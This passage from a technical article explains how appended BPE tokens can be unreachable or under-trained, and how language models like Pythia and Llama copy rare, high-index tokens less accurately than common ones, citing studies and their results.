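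Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so even the 8% from text in other languages came to about 1.2 trillion. Each added token would have occurred 45 million times on average if that text had used only added tokens, but it also used many old ones, so the real average is lower. A few very common tokens account for much of the total, so the rarest added tokens could have occurred very few times.

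The first 100,256 tokens have a similar mismatch for code, so tokens typical of code are probably rarer in the model's training data than you would expect from their low indices.

### Tokens that no merge can reach

Because the tokenizer applies the oldest merges first, an appended token may never appear in any tokenized text. The toy vocabulary, whose first merge joins "e" and "s", can show how this happens. Suppose a second tokenizer, trained on other text, builds "resin" in four merges:

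1. "r" and "e" become "re".
2. "i" and "n" become "in".
3. "s" and "in" become "sin".
4. "re" and "sin" become "resin".

A developer now appends these four tokens and their merges to the toy vocabulary. Given the word "resin", the program applies the oldest merge first and gets r, es, i, n. It then joins "i" and "n" to get r, es, in. Neither "re" nor "sin" can form, because the "e" and the "s" are already joined in "es". Merging therefore never produces the token "resin", even though it has an index and both of its vectors.

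Signe and colleagues appended the merges from a Finnish tokenizer to a list of English merges. The Finnish tokenizer has a single token for "aikaisemmin" ("earlier"), but in the combined list, the early English merges of "e" with "m" and "m" with "in" applied first and kept the Finnish merges from building the word.

Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, find such tokens by tokenizing the text of each token by itself. If the result is not that single token, merging cannot produce the token inside a longer text either. They applied this test to vocabularies extended in the usual way, by training a separate tokenizer on the new language and appending the tokens the old one lacks. They also tokenized 10,000 documents in each language and counted the added tokens that never appeared. The table gives averages over 70 languages, as percentages of the added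 tokens.

| Tokens added | Llama 3: unreachable by merging | Llama 3: never appeared | Qwen 2.5: unreachable by merging | Qwen 2.5: never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 8,000 | 8.2% | 5.1% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| 32,000 | 10.2% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 20.9% |

Llama 3's and Qwen's tokenizers have similar shares of unreachable tokens, but far fewer of Llama 3's go unused. The main reason is probably a shortcut that Llama 3's tokenizer uses and Qwen's does not.

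The shortcut comes from OpenAI's tokenizer code, which tiktoken_rs copies in *vendor_tiktoken.rs*. After pre-tokenization, the program looks up each whole chunk in the vocabulary. If the chunk is there, the program outputs its index; otherwise, it starts merging. According to the developer's comments, the shortcut is there for speed, since common words then need no merging. It also happens to make some tokens reachable that merging alone could not produce.

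Hugging Face's library has the same shortcut as a setting called ignore_merges. The *Tokenizers documentation* defines it as whether to match tokens with the vocabulary "before using merges". Hugging Face staff member pcuenq added the setting to Llama 3's published tokenizer files in *Add ignore_merges*.

The look-up helps only when the token matches a complete chunk. It turns "resin" into one token, but "resins" is still split into r, es, in and s, so a language that adds many endings to its words will benefit less.

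Llama 3's own vocabulary also contains tokens that merging alone cannot reach. Purason and colleagues removed tokens from the end of the vocabulary and replaced them using a method that creates no unreachable tokens. Replacing the last 1,000 tokens left 556 unreachable ones, replacing 16,000 left 173, and replacing 32,000 left none. The last 32,000 tokens include the whole block that Meta added and about 4,000 tokens before it, so Meta probably added most or all of the unreachable tokens.

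A plain second run of BPE would not have left any, which suggests that Meta built at least part of the block in another way. If so, merge order is a slightly less reliable record of frequency in the block than in an ordinary vocabulary, which makes the 48% estimate a little more uncertain.

### Continuing the merges

Continuing the old tokenizer's training leaves no unreachable tokens. Purason and colleagues tokenize the new text with the existing tokenizer, count neighbouring pairs among the resulting tokens, and continue merging from there. In the toy case, the existing tokenizer would split "resin" into "r", "es", "i" and "n". If the word were common enough, BPE might join "r" with "es", "i" with "n", and then the two halves. The final token would be the same as before, but its merges would start from pieces that the old merges produce.

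In their tests, none of the tokens added this way was unreachable. Some still went unused, up to about 7% when 32,000 were added, presumably because they were too rare to appear in 10,000 documents. With Llama 3, the usual method needed about 3 to 4% more tokens than continued training to encode the same text. With Qwen 2.5, it needed 4 to 10% more.

Another approach keeps the second tokenizer but rebuilds its merges. The program in *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) goes through the second vocabulary in order and tokenizes each entry with the tokenizer as extended so far. When an entry comes out as two tokens, it adds a merge of those two to the end of the merge list. Merges added at the end cannot increase the number of tokens in any text. According to the paper, no entry can come out as three or more tokens either, but this is not true in general,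 since "resin" comes out as r, es, in.

Signe and colleagues extended continued training to 21 languages, starting with one and continuing the merges on each of the others in turn. For each language, the program also selects a smaller vocabulary of 24,000 tokens. At every step, it compares the most frequent pair with the most frequent existing token not yet in this smaller vocabulary. If the token is at least as frequent as the pair, the program reuses it, together with the tokens and merges needed to build it. Otherwise, it creates a new token from the pair.

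They compared this with joining the merge lists of separate tokenizers end to end. The table shows the length of the tokenized text relative to a single-language tokenizer's output, averaged over languages.

| Languages combined | Sequential training | Joined merge lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

With four languages, the joined lists make texts a third longer. The results also vary widely with the choice and order of languages, whereas sequential training gives nearly the same result in any order.

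The order in which languages are added determines the token indices. Signe and colleagues add languages alphabetically, so each language after the first adds a block of new tokens that starts again with frequent pairs. Across the whole vocabulary, a high index therefore mostly reflects the language's place in alphabetical order and is a poor guide to how frequent the token is.

### Appending tokens to a trained model

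Extending an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. *SambaLingo* (Csaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted Llama 2, whose tokenizer suits English, to nine other languages. For each language, they added new tokens to the vocabulary and then continued training on one part English to three parts the new language. The table shows the average number of tokens per word.

| Tokens added | Thai | Arabic | Turkish | Hungarian | Russian |
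|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.84 | 4.23 | 3.28 | 2.70 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| 4,000 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| 25,000 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.77 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

For Thai, the first 1,000 added tokens account for almost three quarters of the improvement. Llama 2's tokenizer splits Thai into characters and bytes, so adding a few common combinations greatly reduces the token count. Russian gains little from the first 1,000 because the original vocabulary already had many Russian tokens.

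Software can give appended tokens the highest priority, although tokens with higher indices usually have lower priority. *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) explains that Hugging Face's standard function for adding tokens creates no merges for them. The tokenizer looks for the new tokens in the text before it applies any merge. This makes all of them reachable, but it can also split words differently that the old tokenizer handled well. In the toy vocabulary, "lower" is low, e, r. If a developer added "we" in this way, the tokenizer would take out "we" first and produce lo, we, r.

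### Starting values for the new vectors

When developers add tokens to a trained model, the rest of the model has already learned to work with the old tokens' vectors. The simplest starting values for the new tokens' vectors are small random numbers. A small random unembedding vector gives the new token a score close to zero, which makes it far too probable if the model gives most old tokens strongly negative scores.

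Averages are safer. Suppose the new unembedding is the mean of all n old ones. The new token's score is then the mean of the old scores s₁ to sₙ, and because the exponential function curves upwards,

exp((s₁ + … + sₙ) / n) ≤ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) / n.

One new token can therefore take at most 1/(n + 1) of the total probability. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses this mean for Amharic and Tigrinya. All the new tokens start with the same vector, so the model treats them identically until further training separates them. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) describes Hugging Face's default, which instead draws each new vector at random from a distribution around the mean, so the vectors differ slightly from the start.

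A more informative starting vector for a new token is the average of the vectors for the pieces the old tokenizer would split it into. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses this method to enlarge a vocabulary from about 65,000 to 125,000 tokens. In the enlarged vocabulary, 63,151 tokens correspond to a single old token and keep its vector, and the rest start as averages of two or more vectors. An average ignores order, so if the old tokenizer splits "overtake" and "takeover" into the same two pieces, both words start with the same vector.

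Averaging also means that the model can at first process a new token as input better than it can generate it. If the token's unembedding is the average of its pieces' unembeddings, its score is the average of their scores, which is never higher than the highest of them. A model that always picks the most probable token therefore won't choose the new token, except in a tie, until training has changed its vectors.

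*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) takes a new token's starting values from inside the model. When a word is split into several tokens, the model's layers gradually combine them. For example, the name "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la", and the fifth layer represents the whole name at the position of "la". The method takes the vector from the first layer that represents the whole word and converts it into an embedding and an unembedding, using two mappings learned from the model's existing tokens.

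The starting values seem to matter less after a lot of further training. Csaki and colleagues compared four options in Arabic, Hungarian and Thai: two kinds of random numbers, the mean of all tokens, and the average of the pieces. After 10 billion tokens of training, all four gave similar losses, though the average of the pieces reached that level fastest.

Adding tokens can seriously harm a model that gets little training afterwards. In *LLaMAX*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added tokens to Llama 2 and trained it on only 10,000 pairs of sentences. As they added more tokens, texts took fewer tokens to encode, but translation from English generally got worse. For Romanian, 100 new tokens lowered the translation score from 32.5 to 28.8, and 51,200 lowered it to 17.8. For Bengali, the score fell from 20.1 to 1.1. At around 25 words per sentence, 10,000 sentences contain 250,000 words, or about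 five for each of the 51,200 new tokens, and many of those tokens would not have occurred.

Purason and colleagues used far more text, 24 billion characters of Estonian and English, when they replaced 16,000 tokens in two small Llama 3.2 models. With this much text, both ways of adding tokens gave similar results on translation and other tests, and both cut training time by about a quarter compared with the original tokenizer. However, they found signs that some vectors for the tokens appended from a separate tokenizer had received too little training.

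## Copying accuracy by token index

Ordinary text contains many repeated tokens. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular web dataset for training models, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Copying earlier tokens therefore improves a model's predictions, and language models learn to do it early in training.

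### Induction heads

Much of this copying seems to depend on induction heads. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones. An induction head puts most of its weight on the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and the text has now reached A again, that token is B, and the head raises B's score as the next token.

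This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of B also carries information about A. The induction head, in a later layer, then uses this information to find the position whose previous token matches the current token. A single-layer model would have to be far wider to do the same, according to earlier work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

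To find induction heads, researchers give a model n random tokens and then the same n tokens again. If α(i, j) is the weight that a head at position i puts on position j, the head's prefix-matching score is

(1/n) Σᵢ α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n.

With n = 50, for example, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so a perfect induction head would put all its weight on position 11 and score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) is among the studies that have found such heads in the Pythia models.

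Repetition in the training text seems to produce induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on web text and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Fewer repetitions led to weaker induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair. They also didn't form in models with a context length of 16 tokens or fewer.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues claimed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that models with induction heads continue [A][B]…[A] with [B] "regardless of what A and B are" (quoted by Niu and colleagues). If so, a model should copy an obscure word fragment as reliably as a common word.

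### The copying test

Niu and colleagues tested this with a task they call literal sequence copying. The prompt consists of a random prefix, a target token, a gap of other random tokens, and the prefix again. The model should then produce the target. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node". The first four tokens are the prefix, "struction" is the target, and "Yolk" and "yes" are the gap.

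In the main experiment, the prefix and the gap are each ten tokens long, so a prompt has 31 tokens. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts for each condition and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the target a higher probability than any other token in its vocabulary. A model that chose at random among the 21 different tokens in the prompt would be right about 5% of the time.

The experiment began with frequent whole-word tokens from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from 1961. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a ten-token gap and prefixes of different lengths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained further to follow instructions.

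| Prefix length | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 | 39.6 |
| 2 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With a ten-token prefix, the six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters score between 98.6% and 99.9%, and all four Llama models score 100%. Pythia-160M scores 51.8%, and the three smallest models, with 14 to 70 million parameters, score below 5%.

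The one-token prefix is the closest match to Olsson and colleagues' formula, and with it the models often fail to copy even common words. These errors don't necessarily mean that the models cannot copy, because the prompt contains no instruction to copy and a single repeated word is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too. The Instruct model's low score of 39.6% fits this explanation, since the same model makes almost no mistakes with a five-token prefix.

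### Accuracy by index range

To test Olsson and colleagues' claim, Niu and colleagues divided each vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 consecutive indices, such as 10,000 to 10,999, which gives 51 ranges for Pythia. They built each prompt from the tokens of a single range. They kept the prefix and the gap at ten tokens and report similar results for other lengths.

All the Pythia models from 410M upwards copied the common words more accurately than the tokens of any index range. Among the ranges, accuracy tended to fall as the index rose. Niu and colleagues measured this trend with the Pearson correlation between a range's index and its accuracy. A correlation of −1 means accuracy falls in an exact straight line as the index rises, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

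| Model | Indices compared | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Whole vocabulary | −0.70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Whole vocabulary | −0.70 |
| Pythia-12B | Whole vocabulary | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | First 100,000 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First 100,000 | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First 100,000 | −0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | First 100,000 | −0.94 |

These correlations are far too strong to be due to chance, and they appear in two model families with different vocabularies and training data. This is good evidence that the identity of the tokens makes a difference.

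The correlations measure how steady the decline is, but not how large. A straight-line fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99% would give a correlation of −1, and so would one from 99% to 20%. Niu and colleagues plot the accuracy of each range but don't list the values, so their text and tables don't give the size of the decline.

A rough calculation shows that a small decline could produce these numbers. With 1,000 prompts per range, an accuracy of around 95% varies by about 0.7 percentage points from one sample to another. If this is the only source of scatter and the true accuracy falls in a straight line over 100 ranges, a total decline of 2 points would give a correlation of about −0.64, close to the value for Llama-3.1-8B, and a decline of 20 points would give −0.99. The ranges also differ in other ways, which adds scatter, so the same correlation could go with a larger decline.

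For the same reason, the table can't be used to rank the models. The Instruct model has a much stronger correlation than the model it came from, but this may only be because the latter makes so few mistakes that chance hides more of the trend. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of the differences between individual tokens, so a correlation calculated token by token would probably be weaker. A range with low average accuracy may still contain many tokens that the model copies perfectly.

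The comparison with common words is also imperfect because the Brown tokens are all whole words, whereas an index range also contains word fragments, punctuation and pieces of code. The lowest ranges hold some of the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary, yet the models copied them less accurately than the common words, so frequency alone probably does not explain why the models copied whole words better. Comparing index ranges with each other only partly avoids this problem, since token length and the mix of languages and code can also change with the index.

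The prefix, target and gap in each prompt come from the same range of token indices, so the results don't show whether a model failed to recognize the prefix or gave the target too low a score. Testing rare prefixes with common targets, and common prefixes with rare targets, would separate these two causes.

### The drop at 100,000

In the Llama models, accuracy declines gradually over the first 100,000 indices, then falls abruptly where Meta's added tokens begin. Niu and colleagues call this "a drastic dip". They show it for all four models in a single plot but don't state its size. They have published the code that generates and evaluates their tasks, so other researchers could rerun the test and measure the dip.

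The drop appears in the range from 100000 to 100999. The added block starts at index 100256, so this range contains 256 old tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary and 744 added ones. A typical prompt from this range would have about five old tokens among its 21 different tokens, and the target would be an old token about a quarter of the time. If the models copy old tokens better, this range understates the drop. Comparing the range just before it with the one just after would avoid this mixing.

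Over the first 100,000 indices, accuracy changes little from one range to the next, so the drop cannot simply continue the earlier trend. The added block begins with very common pairs, so if accuracy depended only on merge order, it should recover there. Niu and colleagues describe the added tokens as rare and non-English, but they did not count how often they occur in Llama's training data.

The correlations for Llama cover only the first 100,000 indices. They therefore do not show whether accuracy also declines within the added block.

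### How the gap develops during training

EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, published versions of each model saved at training steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every thousand steps up to 143,000. Niu and colleagues ran the copying test on these versions. The table summarises the results. The amounts of training text are calculated from the total of about 300 billion tokens.

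| Training step | Tokens seen | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 | 1.1 billion | Near zero; at most 0.8% in the lowest index ranges of Pythia-12B |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Clearly above zero, with low indices far ahead |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 4 to 8 billion | High indices catch up but stay behind |
| About 20,000 | 42 billion | The gap stops shrinking |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | The gap remains |

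The timing fits what Aoyama and colleagues found about induction heads. They derived a formula for the step U at which the heads begin to form, given B sequences of C tokens in each training step:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Pythia was trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula gives about 390 steps. Copying accuracy first becomes substantial somewhat later, between steps 512 and 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues saw a similar delay in their own models, whose accuracy rose shortly after induction heads appeared. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the correct token can climb from near the bottom of the ranking to second place without changing it.

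Niu and colleagues therefore also measured the log probability that Pythia-12B gave to the target. It fell for a while, then jumped between training steps 512 and 1,000, and it rose sooner and faster for tokens with low indices. The change may be less sudden than it looks, since there is no saved copy of the model between those steps.

At around step 1,000, the correlation between token index and accuracy was about −0.95. It weakened to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there. Because correlation is a poor measure of the gap's size, Niu and colleagues also tracked the accuracy in the first index range minus that in the last, and the accuracy in the best range minus that in the worst. Both differences were largest when copying first appeared, then shrank and settled at positive values that were similar for all models from 410M to 12B.

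Neither measure is ideal. The first range contains all the single bytes, and the last contains fewer than 300 tokens because the vocabulary ends at 50,277. Even if the true accuracy were 95% in every range, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points between the best and worst of the 51 ranges. The stable trend in the correlation is therefore better evidence that a real difference remains.

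Niu and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training will not close the gap. The Pythia results support this well, since the 123,000 training steps after step 20,000 brought no visible improvement and a 30-fold increase in parameters made little difference. But all the Pythia models learned from the same data, in which the same tokens were rare, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers gave a model many more examples of those tokens. Llama's far larger training set did not remove the trend either, though the correlations do not show whether it made the decline smaller.

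The researchers also looked for an accompanying change inside Pythia-12B. They split its unembedding matrix into 5,120 independent directions and counted how many of them, taken alone, gave the correct answer a score above a set threshold. In every task they tried, the number rose until about step 20,000 and then slowly fell. They suggest this is connected to the narrowing gap between frequent and rare tokens, but the only evidence so far is that the two changes happen at similar times.

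### Harder forms of copying

Niu and colleagues varied the token index only in the plain copying task. Their other pattern tasks used common words and showed that copying also depends on how the repetition is arranged.

In one task, the prefix is followed by some filler tokens, then a fixed token X, then the target. When the pattern returns, the prefix and X are the same but the filler is different. Accuracy falls as filler is added. With ten-token prefixes and gaps, Pythia-12B scores 99.9% without filler, 84.4% with five filler tokens and 70.7% with ten. Llama-3.1-8B scores 100%, 97.3% and 93.7%. An induction head that matched only the current token would do equally well with or without filler, because X comes directly before the target both times. Together with the poor results for one-token prefixes, the drop suggests that the models rely on a match several tokens long.

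Another task shows the model several lists, each followed by the word in a certain position, and then a new list. For lists of four words, Pythia-12B correctly copies the first word 77.8% of the time and the last word 90.1%. Its accuracy is only 22.4% for the second word and 29.7% for the third, close to the 25% expected from random picking. Llama-3.1-8B does better at every position, but its accuracy on the two middle words is still only 40.0% and 33.8%.

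In a third task, the model must choose a label based on which of several marker words appears in a list. With two markers and two labels, Pythia-12B is right 99.4% of the time when the list contains only the marker. Adding ten distracting words lowers its accuracy to 66.9%, compared with 50% for guessing between the labels. As with plain copying, models learn the easier versions of these tasks first, and the differences between easy and hard ones then persist through training.

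Two other tasks require both copying and knowledge from training. The models' ability to translate single words after a few examples grew gradually with training and model size, without the early jump seen in copying. Performance on a task about countries that swap capitals fluctuated throughout training.

### Copying and vocabulary size

Vocabulary size may also affect copying. Godey and Artzi tested this with an even simpler task, in which each sequence repeats a single symbol and every symbol is equally likely to be chosen. They trained models with 135 million parameters and vectors of 576 numbers, using vocabularies of 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. With the largest vocabulary, ordinary models reached only 34% accuracy.

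One proposed explanation for copying errors is that the output layer loses training signal. During training, the errors in all the symbols' scores must pass back through the unembeddings to reach the rest of the model, which compresses hundreds of thousands of numbers into 576. In experiments with 135-million-parameter language models, this step removed more than 99% of the error signal, measured by its norm.

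To get around this, they added a component that chooses an earlier position in the text instead of a token from the vocabulary. If p(v) is the probability that token v comes next, then

p(v) = (1 − λ) p₁(v) + λ p₂(v),

where p₁ comes from the usual output layer and p₂(v) is the total weight that the new component puts on earlier positions containing v. The model itself sets λ, the share given to copying, at each step. Models with this component solved the task at every vocabulary size. The component brought no benefit in models that read and write single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the length of their vectors, which supports the explanation.

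The failure at 512,000 symbols is weak evidence about Pythia or Llama. In that test, the vocabulary is almost 900 times as large as the number of values in each vector, compared with about 10 times for Pythia-12B and 31 times for Llama-3.1-8B. A larger vocabulary also leaves fewer examples of each symbol for a given amount of training, so the task does not fully separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of symbol rarity.

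In a second test, closer to Niu and colleagues' experiment, Godey and Artzi gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a sequence of random tokens from the whole vocabulary, followed by the same sequence again, and measured how well the models predicted the second half. The ordinary models got worse as the sequences became longer. With 1,024 tokens repeated once, a total length only half of what the model had seen in training, the standard model's average loss was 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have had by giving every token the same probability. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of about one in a million, compared with about one in 49,000 for an even guess.

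The model with the copying component predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length, with fewer induction heads. On sequences of 64 tokens repeated once, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, while those with the component had four. Since the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, these results average over common and rare tokens and do not test the effect of token index. But they show that near-perfect copying in a 31-token prompt does not guarantee reliable copying over longer distances.

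## Why rare and added tokens are copied less well

A token's embedding and unembedding both start as random numbers and become useful only through training. Training updates the two vectors on different events, so a token can end up with one well-trained vector and one poorly trained one.

### How training changes the two vectors

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token j in the vocabulary a probability pⱼ. The loss is −log p for the token that really comes next. If yⱼ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, the gradient of the loss with respect to token j's score is pⱼ − yⱼ. Because the score is uⱼ · h, a plain training step of size η changes the unembedding as follows:

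uⱼ ← uⱼ + η (yⱼ − pⱼ) h.

When token j is correct, its unembedding moves towards h, the vector that the model computed from the preceding text. When another token is correct, j's unembedding moves away from h by an amount proportional to pⱼ, the probability that the model gave to j. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) calls these two parts of the update "label hits" and "softmax background".

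A token that occurs once in a million positions therefore gets one strong push towards the right kind of context and 999,999 weak pushes away from other contexts. A token that never occurs gets only the weak pushes, which on average point away from the mean of h. The unembeddings of all such tokens drift in the same direction and become similar.

A token's embedding changes only when the token appears in the input. *TIDE* (2026) considers a training run of 200 billion tokens in batches of 16,384, or about 12.2 million steps. A token that appears in every batch gets an update at each step, while a token that makes up one billionth of the text gets about 200 updates. According to *TIDE*, the most common group of tokens in its data gets about a million times as much total training signal as the rarest group.

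The optimizer can add to the disadvantage. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar method, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. For a rare token, this average jumps when the token occurs and then shrinks until the token's next occurrence. As a result, the method reduces the one update that makes the token more likely and enlarges the many updates in between that make it less likely.

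*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) argues that adaptive optimizers give rare tokens probabilities that are too low, and that smaller steps do not remove the bias. In the extreme case where every step has the same size and only its direction varies, the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling, however improbable the token already is. In tests on a simple model that ignores context, the predicted bias matched the measured bias over only part of the range, and elsewhere the measured bias was larger.

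### Weight decay and shared tables

Developers usually add weight decay, which multiplies a model's parameters by slightly less than 1 at every training step. With step size η and decay rate λ, the factor is 1 − ηλ, so an embedding that gets no other updates shrinks over the whole run to about exp(−Σ ηλ) times its initial size.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) measured the result in OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. The sum there is 26 or 27, enough to shrink a vector to a few trillionths of its original length. Of the 251 near-zero embeddings found, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. None of these tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens, whereas every token that did appear had an embedding between 0.11 and 0.60 long. Unembeddings shrank much less. In a sample of 979 tokens with near-zero embeddings,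 92% had an unembedding longer than 0.3 times the median unembedding length.

Developers apply weight decay differently, so it cannot fully explain why rare tokens are copied less well. Land and Bartolo (2024) report in *Fishing for Magikarp* that Pythia's training code applied decay only to the weights in use at each step, so the embeddings of absent tokens did not shrink. Pythia's copying accuracy still falls as the token index rises, so something other than decay must cause much of that decline.

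For the same reason, a short embedding doesn't always mean that a token is rare. In the models that *TIDE* examined, rare tokens' vectors got shorter during training while common tokens' vectors got longer. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found longer vectors for rare tokens. The paper itself measured how much vectors move during training, and found that those of frequent tokens settle down while those of rare tokens keep moving.

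In models that use one table for both input and output vectors, training updates every row through the output layer at every step, even if the row's token never appears in the input. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B share a table, while Llama-3.1-8B and the Pythia models use separate ones. The drop in copying accuracy at the block of added tokens does not depend on sharing, since it appears in all the Llama models that Niu and colleagues tested.

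### The search for under-trained tokens

People first noticed under-trained tokens because of their odd effects. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and models that use this vocabulary can respond to it with nonsense. Land and Bartolo made the first systematic search for such glitch tokens across many models, using a three-step method.

1. Set aside tokens that contain incomplete characters and tokens that no text can produce, because neither kind fits easily into a test prompt.
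2. Rank the rest by an indicator calculated from the model's vectors. If the model has two tables, the indicator is the length of the embedding. If it has one, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector r. The indicator is then the cosine distance 1 − (uⱼ · r) / (|uⱼ| |r|), which is small when token j's vector points the same way as r.
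3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. The prompts are repetitive, so a normal token gets a high probability. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

The researchers checked the indicators on OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public. All of them correlated strongly with the number of times a token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that a token's vectors reflect its frequency, so the indicators can also be used for models like Llama, whose training data are not public. When the researchers ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% that the indicator had flagged.

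| Model | Source of vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX, built from the same text as Pythia's training data | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
| StableLM2 12B | GPT-4, slightly modified | 1,997 | 138 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 plus added tokens | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 plus added tokens | 2,540 | 462 |
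| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4 plus added tokens | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Pythia and OLMo have essentially the same vocabulary, but OLMo has over ten times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, the number of such tokens depends mainly on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar text.

Llama 3's confirmed tokens include old ones, such as " ForCanBeConverted", and added ones, such as "krvldkf" and "ЎыџNЎыџN". The last contains џ, the letter that makes up two of the first tokens in the added block, and it too looks like text from a corrupted file.

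The tokens confirmed as under-trained are too few to cause a large drop in copying accuracy by themselves. Even if all 556 of the 8B model's confirmed tokens were in the added block, they would make up only 2% of it, so a randomly chosen target would be one of them in about one prompt in 50. Any larger drop must come from tokens the model has only partly learned, tokens the search left out, or something other than under-training.

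### Newer models

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many more failures by asking ten models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies. For each string a model failed to repeat, they looked for another encoding that used only tokens the model handled normally. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Share of vocabulary | Failures repaired by other tokens |
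|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 | 9.6% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% | 90% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 7.9% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% | 88% |

The counts are far higher than Land and Bartolo's mainly because the test is easier to fail. The model has to reproduce the exact bytes, so leaving out a space at the start of a token may count as an error even if the token is well trained. The test also covers incomplete characters and special tokens. Still, these results are consistent with a large drop in copying accuracy at the added block. If half of Llama-3.1-8B's failures were in that block, about a fifth of the added tokens would fail.

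A larger model helps only a little. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model but fails on 14% fewer tokens. In Land and Bartolo's stricter test of Llama 3, the difference was 17%.

The last column matters most for explaining copying errors. There, the model usually succeeds when the same string, in the same request, is spelled with different tokens. So the model can repeat the text, and most of these failures concern particular tokens. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens when they searched for the best replacement, but 38% when they split each token into the two parts that its last merge had joined. (Both figures also include tokens that failed tests of spelling or length.) One likely reason for the lower figure is that the two parts are often rare tokens themselves.

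Which tokens fail depends on what the vocabulary was built to cover. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of coding models, found that most of the under-trained tokens in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder were words or characters from non-Latin scripts. StarCoder2 has a smaller vocabulary, and 44% of its under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them.

A token with a high index can still be trained well. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. The first filled the remaining 10% with pieces of words, and the second filled it with tokens that span several words. Models trained with the second tokenizer had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused tokens, even though the differing tokens occupied the same positions in both vocabularies.

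### Changing frequency and little else

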